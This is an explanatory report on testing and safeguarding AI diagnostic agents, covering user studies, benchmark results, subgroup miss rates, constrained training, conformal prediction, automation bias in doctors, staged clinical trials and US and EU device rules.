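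When the models worked on their own from the full written situation, they named at least one relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was also more likely to name one of the most serious conditions. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

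In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole description. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers even less often, at a rate at least 34 percentage points below that 69 per cent.

Some of the loss during the conversation came from people leaving out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of these the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

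The larger loss came afterwards, when participants decided which suggestions to believe. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39 per cent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

A diagnostic agent might avoid part of the first loss. CASANDE asks about 20 specific questions, so it could ask about a stiff neck that the patient forgot to mention. But better questions would not help a patient who reads the right disease on the list and disregards it. Doctors can also fail to use a good suggestion. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays less accurately than the AI did alone, and another in which doctors using a language model did worse on diagnostic problems than the model alone. Developers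 therefore cannot assume that doctors will make good use of an agent's differential.

All three models are now well out of date. OpenAI made this objection to an earlier study, apparently this one, in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), and argued that it had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. But the old ones could already name a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap.

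Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human participants. The chatbots scored higher with these simulated users than with people, and the simulated results varied less and only weakly predicted the human ones. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. This is direct evidence against assuming that people answer as simulated patients do, although DDXPlus answers the agent's questions from recorded findings, not with a language model. The human participants were acting, however, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it better or be too ill to type. Because nobody was ill, the study could not show whether bad advice led to a missed disease.

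### Early lists and final diagnoses

A study led by a team at Mass General Brigham, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, tested how well 21 language models build a differential diagnosis before they have all the facts. The researchers revealed each of 29 standard cases in stages. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when it had all the relevant information, but 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model failed on the differential more than 80 per cent of the time.

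A model failed a question if any part of its answer was wrong, so the second figure does not mean that the models missed four diseases out of five. If a full answer needs five separate judgements and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, it will get all five right only 17 per cent of the time, a failure rate of 83 per cent. A list that leaves out a heart attack and a list that leaves out heartburn both count as failures. A final diagnosis is a single answer, so it is easier to get completely right.

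The contrast still matters for safety because an agent that questions patients works with incomplete information, where the models did worst. It is also consistent with the premature closure seen in other benchmark tests. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that the models should not be relied on without a medical professional. The study supports that caution, but the models received the information in a fixed order, so it did not measure how well they choose questions. It also did not measure how often they missed any particular severe disease. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students marked the answers against a medical reference manual. The cases were written, so there were no patients to follow.

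### Differences between groups of patients

An average can hide a group of patients whom an agent often fails. If an agent misses 3 per cent of heart attacks in men and 9 per cent in women, and a third of the patients with heart attacks are women, its overall miss rate is 5 per cent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared groups of patients by changing only a label in the vignette. In cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged women in 17 per cent of its answers and men in 14 per cent. It under-triaged Black patients in 17 per cent and white patients in 14 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could plausibly have been anywhere from half to 7.5 times the odds for white patients.

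This design tests whether the word "woman" changes the advice when every symptom stays the same. It therefore cannot show whether the tool fails women because their symptoms differ from those it recognises, which is the usual concern about missed heart attacks. The cases that the doctors classed as clear emergencies also included no heart attacks.

A proper test of whether the agent misses heart attacks more often in one sex would need men and women whose heart attacks doctors had confirmed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5 and 10 per cent, researchers would need about 435 such patients of each sex. If one in ten emergency patients with chest pain has a heart attack or a related condition, researchers would have to test the agent on around 8,700 people, or more if the cases are not evenly split between the sexes.

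The patient's age may also affect how well models diagnose. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, the 21 models produced worse differential diagnoses for young and middle-aged adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine. But the study's 29 cases were divided among several age groups, so one or two unusually hard cases could produce this pattern.

### Tests on people who are ill

Google's trial of AMIE at a Boston clinic comes closer to actual use than a vignette does, because its 100 patients had real symptoms and typed their own answers. It is therefore better evidence that patients can complete such an interview and that a clinic can fit one into its work. But a physician watched these patients' chats, and most users of a public chatbot don't have that supervision.

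The trial was too small to measure how often AMIE misses severe diseases, even with longer follow-up. None of the patients had seemed to need emergency care, so few are likely to have had an immediately dangerous disease. If five did and AMIE listed all five diseases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

Follow-up matters because patients whom an agent wrongly reassures look the same at first as those it rightly reassures. The 2026 study that calculated heart-risk scores from patients' answers to a computer therefore counted major cardiac events over the next 30 days. The program did not diagnose anyone, but the same kind of follow-up would work for a learned agent.

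The right length of follow-up depends on the disease. Thirty days is long enough to detect many missed heart attacks and lung clots, but a missed lymphoma may not be found for months. Researchers also have to trace nearly every patient. Suppose an agent rules out a heart attack in 1,000 patients and five of them have one, so the remaining risk is 0.5 per cent. If the researchers lose touch with 50 patients, including two of those five, they will find three heart attacks among 950 patients and report a risk of 0.3 per cent. Patients who die at home or go to a different hospital are easy to lose, and they are more likely to have had the disease.

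## Safeguards against wrong dismissal and staged clinical testing

A developer can guard against wrong dismissal by training the agent to avoid it, setting rules for which diseases it may leave off its list, and having a doctor read the result. Each safeguard adds questions, false alarms or referrals, and most prevent only one kind of failure.

### A penalty or a limit

The simplest change to training is a larger penalty for missing a severe disease. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 simulated patients have an embolism and the agent loses 0.05 for each question. The agent can learn to conduct a short interview or a long one.

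| Interview | Questions | Emboli missed | Total loss if a miss costs 20 | Total loss if a miss costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 4 of 10 | 330 | 490 |
| Long | 8 | 1 of 10 | 420 | 460 |

At a penalty of 20 per missed embolus, the agent scores higher with the short interview. The three extra questions lower its total score by 150 over all the patients, while catching three more emboli raises it by only 60. The long interview scores higher once the penalty exceeds 50, or 100 if emboli were half as common. The penalty needed therefore depends on how common the disease is, and the bonus that Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave CASANDE for keeping relevant severe diseases has the same weakness.

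Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a limit. The developer sets a maximum miss rate, and the agent learns to earn as much reward as it can without exceeding it. A limit of 10 per cent excludes the short interview however much the extra questions cost and however rare the disease is. A common method is to maximise

reward − λ × (miss rate − limit),

and to raise λ for as long as the miss rate is above the limit. In effect, λ is a penalty that training keeps increasing until it is large enough.

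The limit on missed diagnoses has to apply to patients who have the disease. If only 1 per cent of patients have an embolism, an agent allowed to miss one in 1 per cent of all patients could miss every case and still comply. The developer also needs to limit false alarms, because an agent can reach a miss rate of zero by never ruling out embolism. Questions alone may not be enough to meet both limits, and in that case the agent needs a way to refer the patient.

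A limit on the miss rate enforced in simulation is guaranteed only for the simulated patients. Suppose the agent misses 0.5 per cent of emboli in patients who feel a sharp pain when they breathe in and 5 per cent in those who do not. If 90 per cent of the simulated patients with an embolism have the pain, the miss rate is 0.95 per cent, which meets a limit of 1 per cent. If only 60 per cent of the patients with an embolism at a real clinic have it, the agent misses 2.3 per cent.

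Early limits on diagnostic agents applied to uncertainty or test spending, not directly to missed disease. The agent in *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for a Rare Disease Diagnostic Task* (Besson, Allassonnière and colleagues, 2018) kept testing until its uncertainty fell below a set level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) limited what its agent could spend on tests.

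Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, came closer by limiting wrong diagnoses, though they applied the limit after training. They used the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues to train a language model on emergency patients with abdominal pain, and then did not change its diagnoses or its choice of tests. A second program estimates at each step how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong. If the risk is low enough, the system gives the diagnosis. If not, the model orders another test or, after a set number of tests, the system refers the patient to a clinician. Wu and Rus required that at most 25 per cent of the diagnoses be wrong and that the system diagnose at least 70 per cent of patients, so that it could not meet the error limit by referring nearly everyone.

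In a check on 367 patients, one version diagnosed 280 and was wrong about 51. If its true error rate were 25 per cent, 51 or fewer errors would occur about four times in 1,000. On another 367 patients, its error rate was 16.3 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent when the model determined its own stopping point.

The overall limit did not protect patients with every disease. Among the patients it diagnosed, the system was wrong about 3 of the 85 with appendicitis but 9 of the 18 with diverticulitis. Wu and Rus call the results exploratory because they had seen the outcomes of both groups of patients while developing the method. This version met the requirements in only 6 of 20 different splits of their development data. Their proof guarantees the limit at a chosen confidence level, but only for new patients from the same population and only if nobody adjusts the system after seeing those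 patients' outcomes.

### Rules for leaving a disease off the list

A developer can also add rules to the surrounding program that restrict which diseases the agent may rule out, whatever it learned in training. These rules apply every time, whereas a language model may not follow a safety prompt.

One such rule replaces the single cut-off with a separate rule-out threshold for each disease, calculated from the harm of missing it and the harm of investigating it. Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 patients with chest pain a 0.3 per cent chance of aortic dissection, and three of them have one. With a single cut-off of 1 per cent, the agent would wrongly rule out dissection in those three patients. Lowering the threshold for dissection to 0.1 per cent would prevent this, but would lead to 997 needless blood tests, or about 332 for each dissection.

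Such low thresholds require accurate probabilities, which are hard to check. With three cases among 1,000 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.9 per cent, so the developer could not be sure that these patients were above the threshold.

The program can also forbid the agent to rule out a severe disease unless the agent names a finding against that disease. This helps when the agent never asked the deciding question, a case where a separate threshold does not help. An unasked question does not count as a finding against the disease, and neither does a symptom of another illness. Under this rule, the agent could not have ruled out embolism because of the 58-year-old woman's runny nose or sore throat.

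The developer also has to decide which findings are strong enough to exclude a disease. By West and colleagues' figures, even the absence of sudden breathlessness lowers a 10 per cent probability of embolism only to 4.6 per cent, so the agent should have to satisfy both the threshold and the naming rule. The naming rule could add up to ten questions to an interview if there are ten severe diseases to consider, although one question about breathlessness can serve for several of them. The rule will also leave many diseases on the list because no question can exclude them.

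For those diseases, the agent should name the missing test and say how soon the patient needs it. Continuing the interview is not a safe substitute. Wu and Rus made their model keep requesting tests from hospital records, although more than 60 per cent of the requests at every step returned no result. Its error rate rose from 28 per cent with the patient's initial history to 34 per cent after all twelve requests. This may be a weakness of one model and one set of records, but it shows that an agent can become less accurate when it continues without the results it needs.

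Referrals take up clinicians' time, and the system in this study referred 79 of the 367 patients in its final evaluation, more than a fifth. Wu and Rus set the cost of a referral at 10 units, compared with 12 for a CT scan. At that cost, the system was less expensive per patient than letting the model stop by itself. The system would have been more expensive if a referral cost more than about 22 units. Referrals protect only the patients who follow them up.

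### Lists that contain the true disease at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses data to choose the cut-off, so that the list contains the true disease at a rate the developer has chosen, such as 95 per cent. The agent first diagnoses a set of calibration patients, whose true diseases are known and who were not in the training data. If there are 999 of them, the developer takes the probability that the agent gave to each patient's true disease, ranks these probabilities from lowest to highest, and sets the cut-off at the 50th lowest. For later patients, the agent lists every disease whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

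The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking among the calibration patients, and in 950 of those places the true disease is on the list. The agent's probabilities do not have to be accurate, but inaccurate ones lead to longer lists.

But the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have an embolism:

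| Patients | Number | True disease on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an embolism | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| With other diseases | 980 | 938 | 95.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The agent meets its guaranteed overall rate of 95 per cent even though it misses 8 of the 20 emboli. It could miss all 20 and still reach 95 per cent if it did slightly better on the other patients. Raising the overall rate to 99 per cent would not solve the problem, because it would still allow ten misses, which could be half of the 20 emboli.

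*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns of this uneven coverage between groups, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found it in photographs of skin. The guarantee held overall, but the lists contained the true answer more often than the guaranteed rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

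The direct remedy is to calibrate each disease separately, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes. The cut-off for embolism then comes only from patients who had one. It takes at least 19 such patients to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that the agent will list embolism for a new patient who has one. With exactly 19, the cut-off is the lowest probability the agent gave any of them. If one of the 19 seemed to have a cold and the agent put the probability of embolism at 0.2 per cent, it must then list embolism for every patient at 0.2 per cent or above, perhaps half of all those with a cough. With fewer than 19, it must list embolism for everyone. A 99 per cent guarantee takes at least 99 patients.

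As a compromise for rare classes, the same paper proposes calibrating similar ones together. The coverage guarantee then applies to the group as a whole, so coverage for one disease in the group can again fall short. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar problem in predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease. Its corrections restored coverage for most high-risk patient groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients.

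Calibrating by disease still leaves coverage uneven within a disease, for example between emboli with and without breathlessness. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every kind of patient, and they offer a way to measure the shortfall.

If an agent checks its list of possible diseases after every answer and stops as soon as one remains, it will tend to stop when the list is too short, and coverage may fall below 95 per cent. The developer therefore has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule.

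### Whether doctors notice what is missing

A doctor who reviews the list can restore a disease that the agent dropped, but people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is called automation bias. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. The doctor may follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt, which is an error of omission. A severe disease missing from the list can lead to an error of omission, but most experiments have tested errors of commission.

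Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions, see a language model's answer with its sources, and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. After seeing the model's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers did not assign misleading citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, an agent that gives a plausible reason for dismissing an embolism could make a doctor less likely to object.

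Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

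Other studies found milder effects. In a lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the final diagnosis of pathologists using AI matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of 120 cases. But they had already been wrong without AI in 81 of those 93, so the AI could have misled them in at most 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases in another pathology study. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

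None of these experiments removed a disease from a list to see whether a doctor would put it back. The nearest evidence comes from older software that marks suspicious places on mammograms. According to *Source-Dependent Deference*, incorrect marks made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Omissions may be harder to catch than wrong answers, because a disease missing from the list gives the doctor nothing to check against the findings. Researchers could test whether doctors notice omissions by deleting a severe disease from half of a set of lists, handing the lists out at random, and counting how often doctors restore it.

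Explanations alone may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A more promising change is to show the severe diseases that the agent excluded, each with its probability and the finding against it. An entry such as "Embolism, 0.9 per cent, recent surgery not asked about" lets the doctor question the exclusion. Another promising change is to have doctors write their own differential before they see the agent's. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Writing a list first takes time, which offsets some of the time the agent was meant to save.

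### From silent running to a trial

Safeguards that work in simulation might fail in a clinic, so a developer needs to test the agent on patients in stages, starting where an error can do the least harm.

| Stage | Who sees the result | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | researchers only | misses in real patients, unfamiliar kinds of patients, technical faults | how doctors and patients respond |
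| Supervised use | the doctor, who checks every case | over-reliance, needless referrals, unfinished interviews | rare misses |
| Trial with follow-up | doctors or patients, as in ordinary use | whether more or fewer severe diseases are missed than in usual care | very rare diseases and other kinds of clinic |

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the program runs on current patients while clinicians cannot see its output. *The silent trial* describes how such a trial exposed a failure in a program that recognised blocked kidneys in infants. The program's AUC, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

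A program that reads scans can run silently on images the hospital already has, but a diagnostic agent needs someone to answer its questions. Patients could answer them in the waiting room, with the results hidden from them and their doctor. The interview may still affect care, because a patient who has just been asked about surgery may then mention it to the doctor. Researchers also need a plan for when the agent's hidden list of possible diagnoses includes an embolism and the doctor is about to send the patient home. An independent clinician could watch for these cases, but the trial would then no longer be entirely silent.

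A wrong dismissal in a silent trial harms nobody, because nobody acts on it. This is therefore the best time to collect the hundreds of confirmed cases needed to show a low miss rate, as long as researchers follow the patients afterwards instead of relying on the doctor's first diagnosis. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals test and monitor AI, says that methods for silent trials vary and cites another review that found no formal guidance for them.

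Running the agent silently cannot show how doctors will use its list of diagnoses. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British test that hid the AI's output, which removed any risk of automation bias but also meant the test could not measure it. Supervised use can show how doctors respond. They can record their own differential, read the agent's and note any change, while a second clinician reviews each case before the patient leaves. AMIE's trial in Boston was at this stage but was too small to reveal rare misses.

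Only a trial that compares the agent with usual care can show whether patients are better off. *AI as an intervention* argues that such trials should measure patient outcomes and safety, because AI is worth using only if it improves them. For a diagnostic agent, the main outcome would be severe disease found after the patient has gone home, within a period suited to each disease. If usual care misses a severe disease in 1 per cent of patients, a trial would need roughly 4,900 patients in each group to show that the agent raises this rate by no more than half a percentage point. It would need far more to show this for embolism alone. If the developer retrains the agent during the trial, the results will describe an earlier version.

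### What US and EU device rules require

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on who reads the result. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a medical device, although the FDA's policy is not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Software for clinicians can fall outside device regulation if it meets four criteria, including that the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations rather than relying mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, includes an example close to a diagnostic agent, a program that offers clinicians a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values.

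The exemption does not cover urgent decisions, because a clinician would not have time to review the reasoning. A program that warns of a stroke or a possible heart attack is still a device. An agent that questions people with a cough could therefore be exempt when it supports a non-urgent consultation but regulated when it decides who needs emergency care.

For exempt software, safety depends heavily on the doctor's review, which has not been shown to prevent missed diagnoses. The guidance recommends that the software tell clinicians about missing information, so an agent should disclose the questions it did not ask. But the example also allows the program to name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", without giving a figure for how improbable they must be. The program would therefore need its own threshold for leaving out an embolism.

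The rules for agents built on language models are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which does not commit the agency to any policy (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, which could range from tests on past patient data, through silent running, to a randomised trial. The FDA paper also discusses how to weigh advice that is not urgent enough against advice that is too urgent. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments, and *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing care providers want developers to be responsible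 for the devices' safety.

The European Union exempts less software. Its Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, rising to class IIb if the decision could cause serious deterioration and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that could wrongly dismiss an embolism might well fall into a higher class, even if a doctor reads its list. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the device before sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that AI devices in these classes also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

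The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management and human oversight. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz reports that the Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within it. The duties apply to most AI-enabled devices from 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. A separate revision of the device rules could still change how they interact with the Act (Taylor Wessing, 2026). That revision is unlikely to free diagnostic agents from outside assessment, since almost all medical software is expected to remain in class IIa or above under the proposed wording, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.
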